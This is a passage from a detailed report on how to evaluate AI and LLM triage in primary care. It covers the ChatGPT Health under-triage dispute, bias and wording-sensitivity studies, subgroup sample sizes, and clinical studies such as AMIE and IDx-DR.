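GPT-5.6 Sol caught every emergency in the urology set and sent 4% of the other cases to hospital. Of the cases it sent there, 96% needed to go. If 10,000 patients contacted a service and 1% had an emergency, the model would send 496 to hospital at the same error rates, and only 100 of them (20%) would need to go. Enriching a test set with emergencies does no harm if the researchers report each urgency level separately and readers apply their own case mix. The set still has to contain enough varied non-urgent cases. The urology models did worst on these, correctly identifying between 52% and 88% of the cases suitable for observation at home, depending on the model.

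### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that gives health advice to the public, including how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues in New York began testing it two days later, and reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

Researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results. Three physicians set the urgency levels. The researchers then entered each of the 60 vignettes into ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. They instructed the system to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at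 home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

The 52% under-triage rate comes from 33 misses in 64 responses, all about the same two illnesses, an asthma attack and early DKA. In every miss, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The team also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) in an additional test, and ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate is 17%.

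Sixteen versions of one vignette also tell researchers far less than 16 different patients would. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a clustered sample is worth:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number per vignette, and ρ measures how alike the responses to one vignette are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The miss rates for the four vignettes were 81%, 94%, 31% and 0%, which gives a ρ of about 0.62. The effective sample is therefore 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six. The result is equivalent to about three misses in six cases, which is a reason to investigate but too little to establish a rate. Weilnhammer and colleagues did allow for repeated responses, and their interval for the 5.5% miss rate for psychiatric emergencies runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. Treating all 415 responses as independent would have given roughly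 4% to 8%.

The other widely quoted figure is an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of a reassuring remark. It applies only to the 30 borderline vignettes, for which the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels. The triage level shifted in 13.3% of responses with the remark and 3.3% without it, a fourfold difference. The odds ratio is larger partly because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses within each case. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that occurred with a remark stayed within the acceptable range. In the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, under-triage of clearly urgent or emergency cases was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The study is good evidence that a relative's reassurance can change a borderline decision,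 but not that it makes the system miss clear emergencies.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the 60 vignettes, without the added remarks, through six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested each vignette in its original format and rewritten as a patient might put it, with the same facts. The models answered the rewritten messages either in free text or, when required to, with a single letter. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters, and the ranges in the table show where those two disagreed.

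| Responses below "emergency department now" | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, patient-style message, free text | Six models, patient-style message, forced letter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 / 16 | 0 / 12 | 4–5 / 12 | 0 / 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 / 16 | 8 / 12 | 12 / 12 | 10 / 12 |
| DKA, with measurements | 5 / 16 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 12 |
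| DKA, symptoms only | 0 / 16 | 0 / 12 | 6–9 / 12 | 0 / 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-text misses were less serious than the 50% figure suggests. For DKA without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The two judging models were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored many of these answers as "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

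The free-text misses may not have been only a scoring problem. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The effect of the format also varies, so no simple correction can convert a score in one format into a score in another. In an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma case, three models chose the emergency department in 0–24% of trials when they had to give a letter, and in every trial when they could answer freely.

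The 52% can't be used as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, still less of how often AI in general does. But the replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages safely, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. On the asthma case with measurements, ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency 13 times out of 16, while the other models never did so in 12 attempts with the same answer format, so the format can't explain the difference. ChatGPT Health may have done worse because it was running on a small model, listed in the study log as gpt-5-mini.

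Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer to compare only the basic versions, on which ChatGPT Health missed one emergency in four. This makes it look better than it should, because the basic version was the only one of the 16 versions of the symptoms-only asthma case that it got right. Their argument about the asthma label itself is stronger. The physician who audited their results doubted that a patient who can still speak in full sentences must go to an emergency department. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls to 5 in 32, or 16%. Those five misses are hard to excuse, since it identified early or mild DKA in its explanations but still advised waiting for an appointment.

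Ramaswamy and colleagues also found an error that can be identified without an agreed urgency level. When a patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions. When the same message also included normal blood results, the banner never appeared. Normal blood results don't indicate whether someone is at risk of suicide, so one of the two responses must be wrong.

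Peer reviewers had raised several of the objections before publication, including the small number of emergency vignettes and the unrealistic prompts. Ramaswamy replied that the system was unlikely to do better with real users, because the test cases were complete and well organised. That is plausible, but the study's results don't fully support it. ChatGPT Health missed 5 of 16 DKA cases with blood results and none without them, and its explanations cited some of the normal results as reassuring. Real users can also answer the system's questions, which the test did not allow.

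The fairest format depends on the intended use. People who consult a chatbot at home read its whole answer, so a test should score the whole answer, including the conditions. But a system that books appointments without a clinician's review has to put each patient into one category and can't act on a conditional answer, so the forced-letter format is closer to its task.

In some studies, the set-up may explain nearly all of the result. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) reports almost 100% under-triage on six urgent scenarios, with self-care as the usual advice for a sudden severe headache. The study used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by then. The prompt instructed it to behave as a layperson, so it may simply have been predicting what a layperson would do.

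### Members of the public using the models

All of these tests put the case to the model directly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a member of the public describes the case to the model instead. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

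| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Software playing the participant, with the models' help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models' help | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

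In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, although they had named one about 95% of the time when they read the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. Accuracy fell further when people failed to pick out the right suggestion from those the model had offered. Automated triage would avoid part of this second problem because the system assigns the urgency itself, but it would still depend on what patients choose to type and on consistent answers. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, yet the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

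The software participants did not predict people's results well. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none, whereas people varied much more. Their average scores for each scenario were weakly related to people's scores for choosing the level of care and unrelated to people's scores for naming conditions. A good result with simulated patients, including Verily's, is therefore weak evidence about how real patients would fare.

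Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Current models would almost certainly do better on their own. It is less certain that people using them would also do better, because more medical knowledge doesn't help if the user never mentions the decisive symptom. The participants were also not ill, but were paid £2.25 to imagine that they were. Someone with real chest pain might describe it better than they did, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

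A newer and much larger experiment used people's own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, had 13,917 American Fitbit users discuss their symptoms with SymptomAI, an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, while the other four asked follow-up questions to get more information. The diagnoses from those four were about 28% more accurate on average. Accuracy did not differ significantly between having the agent cover the standard questions that doctors learn (78%) and letting it choose its own (72%). This suggests that developers can reduce the first of Bean and colleagues' two losses by having the software conduct the interview.

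Family physicians read the transcripts of 517 of the conversations and listed five possible diagnoses for each. SymptomAI's lists were significantly more likely to include the right diagnosis (odds ratio 2.56), but the physicians could not ask the patient anything or look anything up. The "right" diagnosis was the one the user later reported getting from a clinician. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported one, so the accuracy figures largely leave out people who never saw a clinician, including any whom the agent had wrongly reassured.

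SymptomAI's test also assessed diagnosis, not urgency. An answer that listed a heart attack fifth, after four harmless explanations, would count as correct even if the user then stayed at home. The experiment is strong evidence for structured interviews, but it does not show how often such an agent would tell people who need care to stay at home.

### What a good case set needs

Tests first need many different cases. Repeating a case helps measure consistency, and in the urology study the models gave the same level three times in a row for 78–96% of vignettes, depending on the model. But researchers shouldn't count repeats as extra patients. Each type of emergency also needs harmless look-alikes, as Cai and colleagues provided, so that a system can't succeed by reacting to a single alarming word.

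The everyday cases should come from real requests, in patients' own words and realistic proportions. Researchers can then add rare emergencies and past incidents, provided they report those results separately. The incidents should include failures by both the software and clinicians. Publishing the cases lets others check the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could examine the 52% figure only because Ramaswamy and colleagues had released their data. But later models may train on published cases, so each new version should also be tested on some unseen ones.

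The system should also be able to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance so that another language model doesn't have to improvise them. They also want researchers to report how much the score changes with the wording or the answer format. A second test, in which members of the public do the typing, would then measure how much accuracy the system loses when patients describe the problem themselves.

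A set of written or simulated cases can show that a locked version is not good enough, or that an update has made it worse. It can also test conditions too rare to appear in any trial. A pass supports only the claim that the system assigns the right urgency to patients who describe their illness as the cases do. Suppose the system catches all 300 emergencies in the set, so its miss rate on such cases is probably below 1%. If one in ten real patients with an emergency leaves out the decisive symptom, and the system misses half of those patients, it will miss at least 5% of emergencies in use, and the test would not detect this.

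## Whether the result holds for every group of patients

The patients who leave out a decisive symptom are unlikely to be spread evenly across the population. Some will be very old, have several illnesses, or be writing in a second language. The fifth premise of the argument for replacement is that the system works for these groups too, and an average can't establish that. A system that misses 3% of urgent cases among nine-tenths of patients and 23% among the remaining tenth has the same overall miss rate, 5%, as a system that misses 5% in every group.

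Few studies of AI triage report results by age, ethnicity, language or deprivation, according to Alamoudi and colleagues, and almost none look at combinations such as older people from ethnic minorities.

### Why a system may do worse for some patients

The illness itself can present differently in different groups. An older person may have a heart attack without chest pain, or a serious infection without a fever. A baby with meningitis can't report a stiff neck. In pregnancy, a headache with blurred vision may be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that raises blood pressure. Someone with both heart failure and lung disease may be breathless every day, so the useful question is whether the breathlessness is worse than usual. A system built mostly around younger adults with one illness could miss all of these, even if the patient describes the symptoms well.

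Patients with the same illness also describe it differently. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026), patients report the same symptom in English, in Hindi written with Roman letters, or in a mix of both within one phrase. A patient with low literacy may send four words where another sends a page.

Finally, the system may give different advice on the same description because of who the patient is or seems to be.

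The remedy depends on the cause. A system should take age and pregnancy into account, because they change what a symptom means. If patients have trouble describing their symptoms, better questions or an interpreter may help. If the advice changes because the patient is poor, the system is using information it should ignore. A group's miss rate combines these effects, so it can show that there is a problem but not what to fix. The cause is easier to find in the Indian system, because its language model only extracts the symptoms, and rules that clinicians can edit then determine whether the case is an emergency. A tester can check whether the model extracted the wrong symptoms or the rules were wrong.

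### What equal performance means

One definition requires equal under-triage rates, so that an urgent patient has the same chance of being missed in every group. Another requires equal predictive value, meaning that a given urgency level is equally reliable whoever receives it. These can conflict when urgent illness is commoner in one group. Suppose a system catches 90% of urgent cases and wrongly escalates 10% of the others in both of these groups:

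| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Urgent cases | 100 | 500 |
| Urgent cases missed | 10 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Urgent cases caught | 90 | 450 |
| Needless escalations | 990 | 950 |
| Share of escalated patients who are urgent | 8.3% | 32.1% |
| Share of patients told to wait who are urgent | 0.11% | 0.58% |

The under-triage rates are equal, but a patient in group B who is told to wait is five times as likely to be urgent. In group A, only 8.3% of escalated patients are urgent. Raising that to 32.1% while still catching 90 urgent cases would mean cutting needless escalations from 990 to 190. A higher threshold for group A would remove some needless escalations, but it would normally miss more urgent cases too, so the under-triage rates would no longer match. Only a system much better at distinguishing urgent from non-urgent patients in group A could satisfy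 both definitions.

A third definition requires that no group be worse off than under present care. Suppose nurses miss 5% of urgent cases among fluent English speakers and 12% among people with little English, who make up a tenth of urgent patients. System X misses 3% and 11%, while system Y misses 6% in both groups. X meets the definition because it misses fewer cases than the nurses in both groups, although it slightly widens the gap between them. Y has equal miss rates but fails the definition, because it is worse than the nurses for fluent speakers, who are most of the patients, and it also misses more cases overall (6%, compared with 5.7%).

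The most relevant minimum standard for replacing clinicians is that no group of patients does worse than under present care. Checking this requires the clinicians' error rate in each group as well as the system's, and Alamoudi and colleagues note that figures for under-triage by ethnicity or deprivation are rare in British general practice. Present care may already be unfair, so a large gap between groups deserves investigation even if the system leaves nobody worse off. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest investigating if sensitivity differs by more than five percentage points between groups or falls below 80% in any of them. They also ask for confidence intervals. These are needed because, with four groups of 100 urgent cases each and a true sensitivity of 90% in all of them, chance alone would produce a gap of more than five points more than half the time.

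### How many patients each group needs

Suppose a test includes 400 urgent cases, about as many as Verily's, and the system misses 20. The miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. A group that makes up 10% of those cases has only 40. If the system misses two of them, the rate is still 5%, but the interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. The system could miss urgent cases in that group much less often than average, or more than three times as often.

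For a group that makes up 10% of patients, matching the precision of the overall figure would take 400 urgent cases from that group alone. If researchers recruited patients in their natural proportions, they would need 4,000 urgent cases in total, which means 400,000 patients if 1% are urgent. If they over-sampled the group instead, recruiting 40,000 patients from it and 40,000 from everyone else, they would get about 400 urgent cases in each with only 80,000 patients.

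The researchers then have to weight each group by its share of the population when they calculate the average. With the miss rates of 3% and 23% from the start of this section, they would find 12 misses in one sample and 92 in the other. Together that is 104 out of 800, or 13%, but the miss rate for the whole population is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%.

Showing that the system is non-inferior to clinicians in each group is even harder, because each group would need 1,860 urgent cases per arm, the number calculated earlier for a two-point margin.

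Researchers should name the groups before they see the results. If they test 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference, even if the AI works equally well for all of them. A developer who chooses groups afterwards could also merge a badly served group with a well-served one until the gap disappears. Combining characteristics leaves few cases in each group. Five age bands, five ethnic groups and five levels of deprivation make 125 combinations, so a test with 400 urgent cases would have an average of about three in each. Alamoudi and colleagues therefore advise treating results for such combinations as exploratory unless they come from large studies at several sites.

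Some groups will remain too small to test. A health service could exclude them from the system's intended use and have clinicians continue to see these patients. This would reduce the expected savings but avoid assuming that the average result applies to them.

### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers can test whether identity alone affects the advice by submitting the same case repeatedly and changing only the label for the patient's social group. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine LLMs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups received mental health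 recommendations six to seven times as often as other patients. The models also recommended advanced imaging more often for people with high incomes.

Many of these differences were towards more care, so comparing only under-triage rates would miss them. They can still do harm, for example if a needless mental health referral delays the search for a physical cause. The differences also vary by model. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese LLMs, Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and judged that women needed less pain medication.

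Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex in their vignette test of ChatGPT Health. In the 14 vignettes where the patient clearly needed a doctor within 48 hours, 19 of 112 responses (17.0%) under-triaged Black patients and 16 of 112 (14.3%) under-triaged white patients. The counts were also 19 for women and 16 for men. The prompts never stated that a patient was white, so the test compared prompts that named a race with prompts that did not.

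The odds ratio for race was 1.96, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53. If ChatGPT Health under-triages a particular case 14% of the time for a white patient, that interval is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 8% to 55% for a Black patient. The result rules out only a very large disadvantage, so the risk for Black patients could be doubled or no higher. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged in their reply to peer reviewers that the result doesn't rule out clinically meaningful under-triage of Black patients. They still credited the system with "resistance to sociodemographic biases" in their revised discussion, which is quoted in the same reply.

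Even the count of 112 responses per group overstates the evidence. Of the 35 under-triaged responses, 33 were the asthma and DKA misses behind the 52% figure. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack so often that race could have made little difference. Ruling out a gap of more than two percentage points at this miss rate would take about 5,000 independent urgent cases per group, or fewer if each case appeared in both versions. The null result therefore doesn't contradict Omar and colleagues' much larger study.

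Even a conclusive null result would not test the other two causes. A system could give the same advice whenever the text is the same and still miss a heart attack in an older woman who reports only tiredness.

### Changing how the patient writes

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces, and anxious or dramatic wording. They gave the messages to four LLMs, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, and allowed for variation in a model's answers to the same message. The share of patients wrongly advised to manage at home rose by about four percentage points on average and by about six with dramatic wording. Overall accuracy did not change, so measuring it alone would have missed the extra errors.

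Women received this wrong advice more often than men. Deleting words that revealed the patient's sex didn't solve the problem, because similar gaps appeared between patients the models predicted to be women and those they predicted to be men. One weakness of these figures is that a small language model both wrote the anxious and dramatic versions and classified the answers. But simple code added the typing errors and spaces, and those changes also increased the wrong advice to stay at home.

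*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors are as easily swayed by tone as LLMs by giving altered cases to ten physicians and five LLMs. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Dramatic wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5's by 16.

Rewriting a message can accidentally change its medical meaning, so the team also looked only at cases where most physicians gave the same answer to both versions. The models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average, while the physicians gained 0.8. This selection makes the physicians look more consistent than they are, but the models still changed their answers where most physicians saw no reason to. The altered wording also tended to increase unnecessary care in this study, whereas in *The Medium is the Message* it reduced care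 that patients needed, so a developer can't correct for tone just by making the system more cautious.

A model's accuracy can depend on how patients describe their illness. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices and checked that the original facts were preserved. Twelve small and medium-sized models were right 63.5% of the time when the account sounded like a clinician's, 54.6% when the patient talked about money and work, and 53.1% when the account drew on family, tradition and metaphor. In one case, the clinical version had the phrase "no hallucinations", and most models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. The patient's version had "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" instead, and most models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations.

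The retellings in patients' voices were more than twice as long and usually added details, so voice may not explain the whole gap. The questions tested medical knowledge, mainly of diagnosis and treatment, and did not test urgency. Instructing the models to ignore the patient's voice removed only 14% of the gap, but having each model first rewrite the account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary halved it. The models sometimes invented plausible details in these summaries, so a triage service that used this method would need to test the summaries as well as the advice.

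The language a patient uses can change a model's advice, and checking the translation would not reveal this. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The model recommended an emergency department in 30% of runs in English and Arabic but in none in Japanese or Hindi, although it rated the symptoms as almost equally severe. Translating the Japanese back into English restored roughly the English rate. Saying that the patient was in the United States raised the rate by up to 77 percentage points in the other languages, and saying that the English speaker was in Tokyo cut it from 30% to 7%.

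The model seems to have guessed the country from the language. That guess may be reasonable for a patient in Tokyo, where the usual route to urgent care may differ, but it is a mistake for a Hindi speaker in Birmingham. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the effect may be larger or smaller with others. A health service knows where its patients live and can give the model that information, so this fault is unusually easy to fix once it has been found.

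Most of the models in these writing experiments are small or several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Singh and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no less sensitive to voice, although the largest model they tested was modest in size. The experiments are easy to repeat, so a developer could run them on every locked version.

### Who is missing from the data

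The studies also exclude some groups of patients or include very few of them. Both of Gourabathina's teams removed cases in which the patient's sex was medically relevant, because swapping it would have changed the correct medical answer. That was sensible for the writing experiments, but it presumably removed pregnancy too. The ChatGPT Health team has left children's care and use in languages other than English to later work, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. *CARE-Bench* includes children and caregivers, but so few that their results should be read with caution, according to its appendix. Verily tested only adults, and Google's SymptomAI experiment recruited people who used a Fitbit.

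*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes other ways people can be missing from health data. People who struggle to get care have fewer records. Staff may record a patient's ethnicity as "other" or "unknown", and researchers may delete the records of people who don't fit their categories.

The answers a study treats as correct can also be biased. Alderman and colleagues cite an American algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a measure of need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients' care, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A triage study that relies on later hospital records could have a similar bias. If urgent patients with little English are less likely to reach hospital after wrong advice, the study will count some of them as correctly sent home, and the system may appear safest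 for this group even though it serves them worst.

More than 350 people from 58 countries helped to shape the STANDING Together recommendations. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who compile datasets and cover documenting the data's origins, contents and limitations. The other 11 are about using the data, and developers who follow them look for effects on "contextualised groups of interest", meaning groups with known or suspected differences in health outcomes that are relevant to the system's intended use. For a general triage service, these would surely include older people and people with little English, whereas a service for pregnant women would need a different list. The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires them. Good documentation shows that a group is missing from a dataset, but filling the gap still requires recruiting patients from that group.

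Under-representation may matter less for LLMs than for older methods. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs coped better than conventional machine learning with missing data and shifts in the kind of data they received. This is a reason for some optimism about groups with few records, but the study also found bias.

### People who don't use the online route

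Even a large test of an online system usually leaves out people who never go online for care. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that younger, richer and more educated patients used internet consultations more, and that the effect on health outcomes was uncertain. Some people have no smartphone or can't read the questions. The Health Foundation's survey found that others don't want AI advice through an app.

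AI triage can affect patients who never use it. They may get through faster by phone if the app reduces the number of calls, or wait longer if app users take the appointments first. Suppose 90% of urgent patients use the app, and the share of them who fail to get care in time falls from 5% to 4%. If the share among the other 10% rises from 5% to 20%, the rate for all urgent patients at the practice rises from 5% to 5.6%, even though every figure from the app has improved.

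In practices that put every request into one digital queue, a receptionist may fill in the form for someone who telephones. The AI then receives the receptionist's version of the symptoms, so results from patients who typed their own may not apply. The same problem arises when relatives or carers answer for a patient. Researchers should test assisted requests separately, and count delays and missed emergencies among everyone registered with the practice, including people who telephoned, walked in or gave up.

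## Studies with real patients while clinicians still decide

A health service can test AI triage on real patients long before it lets the software decide anything. Researchers use four main designs, listed here from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Design | What happens to patients | What researchers can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff decide without seeing the AI's output | How often the AI would have chosen a different urgency level | How patients would have fared on the AI's advice |
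| Supervised feasibility study | Patients use the AI while a clinician watches | Whether patients can use it, and whether obvious problems are common | The rate of rare errors, and how it performs unwatched |
| Accuracy trial with full follow-up | Every patient gets the AI's assessment and an independent one | How many cases the AI misses and how many false alarms it raises | Whether patients end up healthier |
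| Randomised trial on outcomes | Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the AI | Whether the AI changes what happens to patients | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

### Silent running in English general practice

Running a system silently can't harm anyone, but it prevents the system from asking patients questions. The design therefore suits software that reads a completed form. It can only partly test a chatbot, because the information a chatbot collects depends on what it asks.

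The University of Manchester's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* is a four-year study of practices that use Patchs, an online system that patients use to send written requests to their GP. The researchers plan to build new versions of Patchs' optional AI triage feature, ranging from a simple statistical formula to an LLM, and run the best ones silently at practices that have the feature switched off. They will then install those versions at practices that already use AI triage and record how often staff and patients agree with the result. They also plan to break down the results by ethnicity.

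The researchers expect to include 226,821 patients. If 1% are urgent, that is about 2,270 urgent cases, enough in principle to test a two-point margin when the AI and the clinicians judge the same patients. The reference standard is weak because the overall research question is whether AI can replicate clinicians' triage decisions, which makes the clinicians' decisions both the comparator and the right answer. Linking the requests to hospital records, as Sexton and colleagues did for NHS 111 calls, would give the researchers a separate standard.

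In the final stage, staff see the AI's suggestion before they agree or disagree with it. If they agree much more often than during silent running, they may be deferring to the software. The University of Manchester's *Patients happy with AI when used alongside human expertise* discloses that the study's main contact, the GP Benjamin Brown, co-founded Patchs, so an outside analysis would also be welcome.

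A second Manchester study, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations*, looks at live use. Its title describes an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in delays before and after practices switch the AI on, although the University of Manchester's *AI triage in general practice* lists the design as randomised. The university's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage* states that the AI has already reduced delays for urgent patients in a few practices. Without random allocation, a quiet season or an extra receptionist could produce the same improvement. The researchers also count only requests that staff judged urgent, so a patient whom both the AI and the staff wrongly considered routine could wait a week without affecting the result.

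### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is an LLM system that interviews patients by text. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE took a history, summarised it so that the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Each patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

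A physician watched every chat through a shared screen and had to stop it if someone was at risk of harm, the chat seriously distressed the patient, AMIE's advice could do clinical harm, or the patient asked. No physician stopped a chat, but by the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

However, supervisors added remarks for three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming. The first two remarks are central to triage, and without a supervisor those patients might have waited up to five days for someone to raise these points.

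The study could not measure missed emergencies, because the clinic's triage staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how AMIE handles emergencies in practice. They also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, but two patients with these concerns got through because the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit. A service that tried to keep these patients away from AI triage would have the same difficulty, because it often learns the real problem only after the conversation starts.

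Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two patients had missed their appointments, leaving 98. AMIE's first suggestion was correct or very close for 55 of them (56%), one of its top three for 73 (75%), and something on its list of up to seven for 88 (90%). With so few patients, the confidence interval for the 90% figure is about 82% to 94%.

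The final diagnoses are less certain than the eight-week wait suggests. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, often because the illness went away by itself. AMIE may also have influenced the final diagnoses, because the clinicians had access to its list and the internists read the clinicians' notes. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had been able to look at AMIE's transcript or summary, the clinician said the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE scored somewhat higher on the unconfirmed diagnoses than on the confirmed ones, which could be because of this influence or because those illnesses were easier to diagnose.

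A blinded panel of internists also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record as well as AMIE's transcript. In earlier simulations, where doctors could only type, AMIE had done better than the doctors. The blinding was imperfect, since the internists guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases (about 70% of their guesses). The study also had no non-inferiority margin, so finding no significant difference in 98 patients doesn't establish that AMIE's plans are as safe as the clinicians'.

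The participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits, while about half of the participants were under 50. Participants had to speak English as their primary language and use a laptop or desktop computer. Supervisors noted that older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly and had long medication lists.

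The study also did not test a locked version. After 50 chats the system had become too slow, so the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the 90% figure is an average over two systems, each used with about 50 patients.

AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on but was unrelated to its accuracy. A service therefore couldn't rely on that confidence to decide which patients a clinician should see.

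Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished, and clinicians who could see the output found it helpful in 75% of cases. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that pre-visit chats with AMIE are "safe and feasible" in such a clinic. The study provides good evidence of feasibility, but its safety finding applies only to patients whom staff had already triaged and a physician was watching.

### The trial that let an AI work alone

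The fullest precedent for replacing a clinician's judgement in primary care comes from eye screening. In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything. IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of the retina and, without a clinician reading them, decides whether the patient needs an eye specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 test of IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites.

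The developer paid for the trial but had no access to the system during it. An outside company locked the software and held the results until the end. The clinics' own staff, who had never photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the AI's result.

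The researchers had set their goals in advance, after discussion with the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| | Goal | Rate the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

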